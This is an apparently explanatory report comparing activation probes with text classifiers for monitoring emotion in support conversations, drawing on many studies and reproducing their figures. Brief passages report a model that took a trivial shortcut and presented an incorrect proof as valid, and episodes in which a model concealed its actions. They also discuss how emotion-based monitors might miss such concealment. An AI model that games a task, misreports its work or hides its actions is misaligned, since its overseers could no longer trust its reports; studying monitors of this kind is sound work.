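An "angry" score for a support conversation is hard to use unless the operator knows which speaker it describes. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which they chose the emotions of the human and the assistant independently. They then built separate vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion, both on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns.

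The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and the same was true of the vectors for the listener's emotion. But for the same emotion, the speaker and listener vectors were nearly perpendicular. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names made little difference.

The researchers therefore found no "angry user" vector that works throughout a conversation. To follow the customer's anger, the shop would need to use the speaker vector for "angry" on the customer's messages and the listener vector on the assistant's replies. The vectors built from stories are closer to the speaker vectors, so on a reply they mainly track the emotion concept in the assistant's words. The listener vectors measure the customer's anger imperfectly, because they also seem to include some of the speaker's likely reaction to it.

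Emotion scores shift within a few tokens when the speaker changes. In the eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores at the colon before the reply. The scores at the colon better predicted the emotion in the reply. The "loving" score rose at the colon in all eight prompts, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

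### A signal that changes from phrase to phrase

Emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the words about to come. Sofroniew and colleagues showed this with two versions of a message from someone planning a party for a tenth wedding anniversary. In one, things have been "really good" in the marriage lately, and in the other they have been "really hard", but the description of the party is identical. In early layers, the "happy" score differed at the word "good" or "hard" and then became nearly the same for both versions. Later layers carried some of the difference through the description of the party, and the difference grew again at the colon just before the model's reply.

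The model can also recover an emotion it is not currently representing. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them, the activation for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the activation for the other person's emotion stayed low.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that a probe could detect at every token, whether or not it affected the current words. They trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues covering 15 emotions, including some in which the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, its scores were very low, and even the top-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. The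 researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. This result is a good reason to read a probe's highest-scoring passages from ordinary text before trusting its held-out accuracy.

If the model tracks a lasting mood, it may do so by attending to earlier tokens when the mood is relevant. Averaging "angry" scores over a conversation therefore measures how often anger was relevant, and the average could fall during a polite exchange of order numbers even if the customer was still furious.

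### Replications on open-weight models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outside researchers have tested the findings on models they can download. Hollowell's replication is the closest to the original, using the same 171 emotions and story prompt, with 205,200 new stories by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each write its own stories, nine per emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions.

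| Study | Model | Emotions | Texts | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | Stories by Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 171 | Stories by Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 | Stories by Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | Stories by Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
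| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 27 | Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the last three rows give the best layer for each measure, and Sun and colleagues compared the components with the model's own ratings of the emotion words. Still, valence appears as the leading component in every model, regardless of who wrote the texts.

Arousal is much less reliable. When van der Ben and colleagues used stories written by Apertus instead of Gemma, the arousal correlation fell to 0.21 or less in both models they tested. Hollowell found a clear arousal component only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, so does not count it as replicated. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, which may explain Sun and colleagues' weaker result.

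Sun and colleagues raised the arousal correlation to 0.87 by combining several components. When they applied the combined directions to 44,728 single words with human ratings, the correlation was still 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Single words are a hard test because intensity often depends on the situation. Even so, an operator should test an arousal score on the kind of text it will be applied to before using it to decide which customers are most upset.

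The replications also weaken the rule of thumb that middle layers are best. In Apertus-8B, the valence correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and passed 0.60 only at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was highest at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which stories were used, and with the Apertus stories it was close to zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the vectors barely changed at that point, so the valence information was probably still present but no longer in the first component. Fitting a new direction at each layer would avoid the problem.

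In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained a classifier for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. The resulting map was roughly V-shaped in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. The bend means that emotions become more intense as they become more pleasant or more unpleasant, so a straight line from negative to positive only approximates the map. Choi and Weber found the curvature modest and linear methods adequate.

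Most of this work uses English text, but Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) report in *Emotions Where Art Thou* that linear probes also performed well on emotion datasets in five languages. This is encouraging for a shop with customers abroad.

### Misleading scores on single tokens

Hollowell's replication also revealed practical problems with using the vectors as monitors. Hollowell ran them on 47,274 ordinary documents and found the highest-scoring token for each emotion. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family scored highest on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for someone's name. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top results for both "desperate" and "surprised".

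The passages around these tokens usually expressed the emotion the vector represents, so the vectors are more reliable over a stretch of text than at any one token. This is a problem for max pooling, because one stray token can set the score of a whole message. An operator who wants to catch brief outbursts could average the scores within each sentence and then take the highest sentence average.

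Scores for different emotions are also not directly comparable. Hollowell tested the vectors on 12 messages that Sofroniew and colleagues had written to suggest particular emotions, such as one about an eviction notice for "desperate". The intended emotion did not have the highest raw score for any of them, because some vectors score high on almost any text. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score, the intended emotion was among the top 15 for all 12 messages. Hollowell regards this only as a clue, because the correction was made after the original test failed. But an operator can easily measure each vector's usual score on ordinary messages and look for departures from it.

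### The dispute over the word "emotion"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on a person under the influence of an emotion. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even this claim is too strong. In their account, emotions help people interpret situations and also reorganise how people process what comes next. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions.

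Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's vectors show something like interpretation. But brain studies have found that the same human emotion produces variable patterns of neural activity, so a single consistent vector for fear looks to them more like a representation of what fear means than a state of fear. They also see no reorganisation in Claude, noting that each pass through the network has the same fixed structure. This last argument is less convincing, because how strongly a model draws on each earlier token still depends on the text, and they do not measure whether emotion vectors affect that. *Functional Emotion Without Character*, a 2026 paper on the same findings, also says that the strongest evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

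The shop does not have to decide whether its assistant has emotions. The objection still matters for monitoring because the vectors may represent the meaning of emotion words, so a score could rise when nobody in the conversation has the emotion. For example, a customer who calmly orders a book about bereavement might raise the "sad" score. The operator can test for this by scoring calm messages about emotional subjects and counting the false alarms.

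*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a more serious problem for monitoring. A "desperate" vector built from stories may track a lack of options instead of desperation, because people in desperate situations usually have few options left. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion reduces this risk, but Claude could still have written worse circumstances for the desperate characters.

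Peiris cites an episode from Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" score rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial shortcut. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this suggests that the vectors track whether the model has a way forward. The episode is also consistent with the emotional interpretation, since a person who wrongly believed they had succeeded would feel satisfied too. Under either interpretation, a high "satisfied" score is not evidence that the work is correct.

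Peiris also points out that probes built from 171 emotion vectors cannot detect anything perpendicular to all of them. The same safety report describes episodes of the model concealing what it was doing. Anthropic analysed these with other interpretability tools but did not report their emotion scores. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on those episodes. If the scores stayed flat while the other tools detected concealment, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss that behaviour.

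## Setting up a text classifier for comparison

A probe's results mean little without a text classifier to compare them with. Text classifiers range from a list of words to a large language model, and a probe that outperforms the simplest kind may still do worse than a more capable one.

### From words to a score

The earliest sentiment classifiers, as Di Palma and colleagues recount, relied on dictionaries of positive and negative words. Suppose a customer writes, "Great, my refund is late again." If the list gives "great" a value of +3, "late" a value of −1 and every other word 0, the score is

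3 − 1 = +2

and the label is positive. The list misses the sarcasm, but it needs no training data and anyone can see where the score came from.

A bag-of-words classifier learns the values from labelled examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version in a study of unsafe prompts. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, using a weighting called TF-IDF. In its simplest form, the number for a word is

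count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

If "refund" appears in 900 of 1,000 support messages and "disgusted" appears in 10, one use of "refund" counts for about 0.1 and one use of "disgusted" for about 4.6. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, as a linear probe learns a weight for each number in an activation. The classifier ignores word order, but adding pairs of neighbouring words lets it distinguish "not happy" from "happy".

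RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, language models that convert a text into activations but do not write replies. An encoder's activation for a word can depend on the words both before and after it. To fine-tune an encoder for sentiment, a developer adds a small output layer that gives one score per label, then trains the whole network on labelled texts. Unlike training a probe, this changes the model's own weights. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) similarly fine-tuned Llama and Gemma chat models, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a classification layer. They trained the models to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm rather than to classify sentiment.

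A prompted language model needs no further training. The operator gives it the message, asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and reads the logits for the two possible answers. If the sarcastic message produces a logit of 1 for "positive" and 3 for "negative", a softmax converts them into a probability:

P(negative) = e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) ≈ 0.88

If the model returns only a label, such as "negative", the operator has no threshold to adjust. McKenzie and colleagues applied a softmax to the model's scores for two complete continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. This avoided refusals, which were common when they asked models to judge sensitive conversations.

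Guard models are language models already trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares probes with several guard models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each of which requires a separate model call. A guard model is a sensible comparison for a probe that detects harmful behaviour, but a poor one for a sentiment probe, because negative text, such as a furious complaint about a refund, can be safe.

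### Choosing the text

The classifier should label the customer's messages to monitor the customer's emotion, and the assistant's replies to monitor the assistant's tone. Either task may require earlier messages as context. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues marked the last message in each excerpt and told the classifier to judge only that one. They used separate classifiers for user messages, assistant messages and exchanges between user and assistant.

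Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, gave their classifiers up to five messages before the one being classified and up to five after it. That works for research on finished conversations. Later messages aren't available during live monitoring, so a test that includes them will probably overstate how well the classifier would do in use.

The operator also has to choose between scoring messages and scoring conversations. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if a classifier flagged any message in it, and they note that this favours false positives in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag is

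1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% for five messages
1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% for fifty messages

For their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, they instead gave the classifier each whole conversation in a single query. This can also help the classifier detect gradual changes. In describing its work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI says that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

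How common a behaviour appears depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. Nguyen and colleagues examined conversations on the companion apps Replika and Character.AI for signs of emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether the user's reaction to something was justified. These signs appeared in 9.8% of the users' messages but in 63.2% of the conversations.

### Labels and the people who supply them

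A classifier and a probe that disagree about a message may both be right if they define sentiment differently. For example, "Thank you so much for your patience with me, but the refund still hasn't come" has a positive tone but expresses a negative opinion. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes this problem with a sentiment classifier made by prompting Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic prompted the model to rate how people express themselves and ignore the subject, so calm or joyful words about death counted as positive. Public datasets of film reviews instead label the reviewer's opinion of the film. When Anthropic's staff read the cases where the classifier disagreed with the datasets, they found that most came from this difference in definition.

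Even converting one set of labels into another can change the result. Anthropic's classifier could output "neutral", but one of the film review datasets has only positive and negative labels. The company counted the neutral outputs, 11.6% of the total, as positive. Counting them as negative would have given a different accuracy.

People also disagree about labels, which limits what any test can measure. Nguyen and colleagues had three to five people label each conversation independently, then kept the labels that a majority supported. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

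α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median alpha for the signs of overreliance was 0.73, which is decent for a subjective task.

The correction for chance matters when a behaviour is rare. Two people who each flag 5% of messages at random will agree about 90% of the time, because they both leave most messages unflagged. Anthropic reports uncorrected agreement between human raters and Claude on 100 conversations: 93.9% on whether the user was mainly generating content, 89.8% on whether Claude pushed back and 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. Readers can't tell how much of this agreement was due to chance without knowing how common each label was.

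Experts also disagree on labels. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable. A monitor that matched one clinician's labels 75% of the time on such a task would be doing about as well as another clinician.

McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their test conversations and checked some of the labels by hand. They also removed conversations that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to classify in real use. If the same language model also acts as the text classifier, its score may be too high, because mistakes it makes in both roles are counted as correct answers.

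### Rules for a fair comparison

**Both monitors should receive the same text.** If a probe reads the activation at the colon before the assistant's reply, the classifier should receive everything up to that colon, including the shop's hidden rule about credits. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) follows this rule in a study of story events, cutting off the text at the exact character where the researchers recorded the activation.

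Visible reasoning is easy to overlook when choosing what text to give the classifier. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene, and compares probes with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the model's input. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, but substantially better afterwards. The paper concludes that information about the decision emerges during the reasoning. This is plausible, but the classifier never received the reasoning and might have matched the probes if it had.

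Both monitors need the same labelled training examples, because the choice of training data can matter more than the choice of monitor. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes and fine-tuned classifiers on the same synthetic dataset. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's tests on toxic prompts, the same probe design had an F1 of 84.5% when trained on examples from the same dataset as the test prompts and 72.9% when trained on another dataset.

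Prompted classifiers are often given fewer labelled examples than the probes they are compared with. Di Palma and colleagues trained their probes on between 6,000 and 8,530 labelled texts per dataset, but gave the prompted Llama models a few examples at most. The probes generally did better, which reflects the benefit of labelled data as well as of activations. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used can improve it significantly. If the shop gives its probe 32 of its own messages, it should also include them in the classifier's prompt or use them to fine-tune the classifier. The prompt should also contain the definitions that the human annotators followed.

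**Settings and thresholds should be chosen on data separate from the test data.** This includes the wording of a classifier's prompt as well as the layer of a probe. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts per model on development data and used only the best one on the test data. The choice of prompt made a large difference, especially for smaller models, so a classifier with a single untested prompt would be an unfairly weak baseline.

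The shop could divide its labelled messages into three parts, keeping all of a customer's messages in the same part so that neither monitor can benefit from recognising someone's writing. It would train on the first part and use the second to choose the layer, the prompt and the thresholds, setting each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. It could then compare how many angry customers each monitor catches in the third part. It should also recheck the false positive rates there, since they may no longer be equal.

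The test data should contain about the same proportion of positive cases as real traffic, or the shop should correct for the difference. Nguyen and colleagues built test sets in which one message in five was positive, so that they could compare their 14 classifiers. They warn that their precision and F1 figures do not apply at natural rates, which can be much lower. Emotional dependence on the AI, one of the behaviours they classified, appeared in only about 1.4% of users' messages.

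Every comparison should include a simple classifier based on words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a TF-IDF classifier and the strategy of always guessing the most common label. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on a small Llama model to distinguish ten emotions in short descriptions of people's experiences, using only the training data to choose the layer. The probe was 63.6% accurate, compared with 54.6% for a TF-IDF classifier and 10% expected from guessing, so most of the probe's accuracy was achievable from vocabulary alone.

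The gap was smaller still in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a paper on excessive agreement with users. A TF-IDF classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes for one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. The study of unsafe prompts mentioned earlier also included a classifier that used only the number of characters. This baseline is worth copying because angry customers may write longer messages.

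An operator has little reason to use a probe for its accuracy if it doesn't beat the word-based classifier. A fine-tuned encoder or a prompted language model might match even a probe that does, so the comparison should also include the best text classifier the operator could afford to run.

### Monitoring emotion in real conversations

The largest studies of emotion in chatbot conversations have used prompted language models as classifiers. Phang and colleagues built 25 of them. Five broad classifiers tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 tested for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name, and each ran only if a related broad classifier had returned a positive result. The researchers applied them to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading the text.

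Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group, so an operator should also check how flags are distributed across users.

The researchers also ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 participants. In ordinary use, most classifiers had responded 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. People who wanted an emotional conversation had probably been choosing voice. The classifier scores alone could not have distinguished this from an effect of voice itself.

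Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgements of individual conversations. Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often, which gives the classifiers some outside support. This evidence makes them credible for comparing groups, but it only weakly supports acting on a single flag.

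A drawback of the two-tier design is that the specific classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones miss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how Claude might disempower its users, measured the loss from a similar screening step. The screen kept almost 90% of the relevant moderate or severe conversations, and the rest never reached the main classifier.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. Classifiers removed conversations about tasks such as writing stories and blog posts, then sorted the rest by type. Only 2.9% of conversations were emotional or personal by Anthropic's definition, and in most of those, people sought advice or coaching. For conversations with at least six user messages, Anthropic compared the sentiment of the first three with that of the last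 three and found that it usually rose slightly.

Anthropic doesn't claim that users felt better afterwards. People often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language, which would raise the score even if their mood stayed the same. The shop would see the same pattern if customers opened with a complaint and ended by confirming their address.

Very rare emotions are harder to measure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the model. At that rate, a classifier that caught every case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of other messages would produce more than three false flags for each correct one. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

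Anthropic's later *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also examined the assistant's side of the conversation, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade about 38,000 conversations for sycophancy. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Staff checked only a small subset by hand, and one Claude model judged the replies of others, so the figures could be too low if the models share blind spots.

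Nguyen and colleagues used far fewer conversations (114), but had people label all of them. Prompted open-weight models detected 12 of the 14 signs of overreliance well enough to meet the researchers' criteria, and missed the two rarest completely. These results are somewhat optimistic because, for each sign, the researchers chose the best of many combinations of model and prompt using the same data that produced the scores. One classifier got a perfect score, but on a sign that occurred only seven times.

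The researchers ran these models on their own systems to protect the users' privacy. With open-weight models, the same setup would let them record activations and test a probe against the human labels. However, the probe would read the activations of a model processing a finished transcript, not those of the companion app that wrote the replies.

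## Comparing accuracy and false alarms

Two studies directly compare probes with text classifiers on sentiment. Both use short public texts and focus on accuracy, so they don't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary conversations. The evidence on false alarms comes from monitors for related attributes, such as harmful requests.

### Film reviews and short emotional texts

Di Palma and colleagues compared their Llama probes with two methods that classify the text itself: prompting the same Llama models for a label and fine-tuning the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The prompting figures are for the best of three prompts on each dataset.

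| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion (six labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama, 1 billion parameters | 72.10 | 68.98 | 69.23 | 34.75 |
| Probe on the same model | 94.50 | 94.00 | 89.40 | 78.80 |
| Prompted Llama, 3 billion | 91.54 | 93.06 | 87.43 | 46.45 |
| Probe on the same model | 95.94 | 95.23 | 90.90 | 82.20 |
| Prompted Llama, 8 billion | 93.41 | 94.61 | 90.24 | 56.05 |
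| Probe on the same model | 96.05 | 95.79 | 92.03 | 86.85 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 90.38 | 94.30 | 88.08 | 84.16 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.99 | 95.34 | 86.71 | 87.65 |

On the three sets of film reviews, the probe's lead over prompting shrinks from 20–25 percentage points for the smallest model to 1–3 points for the largest. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these, so a well-prompted one may match a probe at telling positive text from negative.

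On emotions, the largest model's probe still leads prompting by 31 points, but most of that lead probably comes from labelled data. A prompted model has to guess the dataset's distinction between joy and love, while the probe learned it from 6,000 examples. RoBERTa and DeBERTa could also learn it from labelled examples, and they did about as well as the probe without using Llama's activations.

The prompts were also weak. The few-shot prompt for polarity contained one example about a product and one about customer service, although the test texts were film reviews. Another prompt was meant to encourage step-by-step reasoning, but its instructions were to reason privately and output only a number, so the model couldn't write any reasoning down. With that prompt, the smallest model scored between 49.92% and 50.00% on the film reviews, which is about what it would score by giving every review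 the same label.

The probe scores, on the other hand, are probably a little too high, because Di Palma and colleagues appear to have used the test data to choose the best layer, pooling method and classifier. For the largest model, 32 layers, six pooling methods and twelve classifiers give 2,304 combinations, and the best score among that many will be partly due to luck.

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a score, is

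√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of test texts)

The standard error for an accuracy of 96% on the 1,821 sentences of SST-2 is about 0.5 percentage points. The probe leads DeBERTa by only 0.06 points, or one sentence, so they are tied. On Rotten Tomatoes, the probe leads the better encoder by 4 points, which is probably too much for chance alone to explain. However, the same Llama model with a simple prompt is less than 2 points behind the probe.

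The probe's ranking also depends on pooling. The largest model's best last-token probe scored 92.73% on IMDB, below both encoders and the prompted model. On emotions it scored 68.85%, about 15 points below RoBERTa.

### Probes that learn which tokens and layers to use

Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset, chose between them on a separate validation set and used the test set only for the final scores. Their probes use every token at every layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors into a single vector, which a linear classifier labels.

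They tested three ways of combining vectors. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each number, with nothing to learn. Scoring attention learns a list of weights w and uses it to give each vector x a score:

s = tanh(w · x)

It then takes a weighted average of the vectors, with each weight proportional to exp(s). The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no vector can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. The probe can therefore give extra weight to the word "furious" in a long message, but the other words still contribute to the average. Multi-head self-attention is more flexible because it combines information across the vectors before pooling, much as a layer of the language model does.

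| Probe | Learned parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 to 18,000 | 94.07% | 92.29% | 69.18% |
| Scoring attention | about 100,000 | 95.05% | 94.42% | 84.58% |
| Multi-head self-attention | about 35 million | 95.15% | 95.39% | 87.68% |

Meyoyan and Del Corro also list baseline scores from Di Palma and colleagues but mixed up several of them. For example, they swapped the SST-2 scores of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Compared with the original figures, the self-attention probe is 0.2 points behind DeBERTa on IMDB, 0.6 behind on SST-2 and 0.03 ahead on emotions. The emotion score varied by about a point between training runs, so that result is another tie. The comparison is approximate because the two studies divided the IMDB reviews differently.

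On the same model, Di Palma and colleagues' best probes beat the self-attention probe by only 0.1 points on IMDB and 0.6 on SST-2. This small gap suggests that choosing settings on the test data did not inflate their polarity scores by much.

Direct pooling combines layers as well as tokens, so its low emotion score doesn't show that simple pooling fails on emotions. Di Palma and colleagues reached 82.20% on the same model by pooling the tokens of one early layer. Averaging that layer with all the others may hide information that is clear in that layer alone, so some of the gain from learned attention probably comes from finding the right layers. An operator who already knows a good layer may not need a probe with 35 million parameters.

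Neither study tested a word-based classifier on these texts. This gap is important for emotions because the larger models' best emotion probes used the earliest layers and so relied heavily on which words were present. A TF-IDF classifier might perform nearly as well.

Meyoyan and Del Corro also tested MULI, a method that needs no access to the model's intermediate layers. It trains a classifier on the logits for the first token of the model's reply. MULI scored 93.19% on SST-2, higher than direct pooling, but only 86.50% on IMDB and 64.05% on emotions.

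### Harmful and high-stakes conversations

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with guard models and prompted language models for detecting harmful requests. It uses WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to trick a safety system. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters, trained on activations from Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an F1 of 86.86%, compared with 86.63% for GPT-4o mini, 83.24% for Claude 3 Haiku, 82.03% for o3-mini and 76.85% for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

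Another probe can use products of the numbers in an activation as well as the numbers themselves, so it can respond to combinations of them. Its F1 was modestly higher, at 88.50%, but it had about 250 times as many parameters.

The comparison favours the probe, although it is still impressive that a probe this small matches a language model. The probe learned from about 69,000 labelled prompts in the same dataset, while the language models received a general description of what counts as unsafe. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did little to optimise the prompt. The language models are also small or old by current standards.

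Meyoyan and Del Corro's results on the same dataset suggest that the probe succeeds mainly because of its training data. They report an F1 of 88.55% for their self-attention probe and 88.9% for WildGuard, a guard model that other researchers released with the dataset. Two other guard models scored 82.1% and 70.4%. Monitors designed or trained for this dataset thus score about the same whether they use text or activations, and more general text classifiers mostly score lower.

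McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers at detecting high-stakes conversations, which could lead to significant harm. They tested both on six datasets that differed from the training data. The probes used activations from Llama 3.3 70B and reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. They did better than fine-tuned or prompted models with 1 billion parameters and about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion. The prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the smaller prompted ones.

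At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but that model caught more of these conversations at the 1% rate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text classifiers could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

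Even these figures are uncertain at such a low false positive rate. The smallest test set has 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm there gives a rate of 2.3%.

Given enough extra labelled examples from the datasets used for testing, the probes overtook the best prompted model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same examples, so the experiment doesn't show that probes benefit more from them than the classifiers do.

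### Training on a handful of positive examples

The shop from the refund example could easily collect thousands of ordinary messages, but it might have only five from customers in serious distress. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation using probes that detect spam emails and dishonest answers from a language model, not sentiment. For each task, they compared training on a balanced set with training on the same few positive examples and many more negative ones (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers).

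The extra negative examples helped most when there were only 1 to 10 positive ones. Among the five probes with the highest AUROC, the extra examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The share of cases caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

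A likely reason is that the negative examples capture how ordinary texts differ, so the probe is less likely to respond to one of those differences instead of the target. The linear probes also used a weighted loss, which makes each error on the rare class count for more. With 5 positive and 1,750 negative examples, each positive example counts 350 times as much as each negative one. Without these weights, a probe could do well in training by labeling every text negative.

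Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, raising the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 10 percentage points. Multiplying the positive examples by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated emails, some of which were very similar to one another.

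The gains are for the best-performing probes, so a typical probe may gain less. The experiment also cannot show whether a probe beats a text classifier, because the researchers kept only emails that the model classified correctly when prompted for the spam test. The prompted model would therefore have scored 100% on those emails.

For the shop, these results favour training on all its ordinary messages, weighting the five real cases heavily and adding perhaps five generated ones. It would still need other real cases to test the probe on, because with only five in total it couldn't measure the probe's accuracy with any confidence.

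### When the target is rare

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a customer in serious distress. The monitor catches 90% of these and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms, but 1% of the other 99,900 conversations is 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

If each alarm takes three minutes to review, staff will spend about 54 hours finding 90 customers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms, and 47% of all alarms are correct.

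The general formula for this share, the precision, is

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that contain the target, r is the share of those that the monitor catches and f is the false positive rate. At least half the alarms are correct only if f is no greater than p × r / (1 − p). For a rare target, that is roughly the share of all conversations that are true cases the monitor catches. In the example it is about 0.09%.

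Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% usually means raising the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more real cases, so it probably won't still catch 90% of them. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. In their balanced test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, about 98% of its alarms at that threshold would be correct. If the same rates held where one conversation in 1,000 was high-stakes, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. For the best language model, which caught 55%, about 5% would be correct.

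Oldfield and colleagues' results show the same effect in real data. They tested their linear probe, trained on WildGuardMix, on two other datasets. In ToxicChat, about 7% of prompts are toxic. The probe caught 79% of these and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the non-toxic prompts, and only 33% of its alarms were correct. In a dataset from OpenAI, about 31% of the texts are harmful. The probe wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless texts, yet 54% of its alarms were correct because harmful texts were more common.

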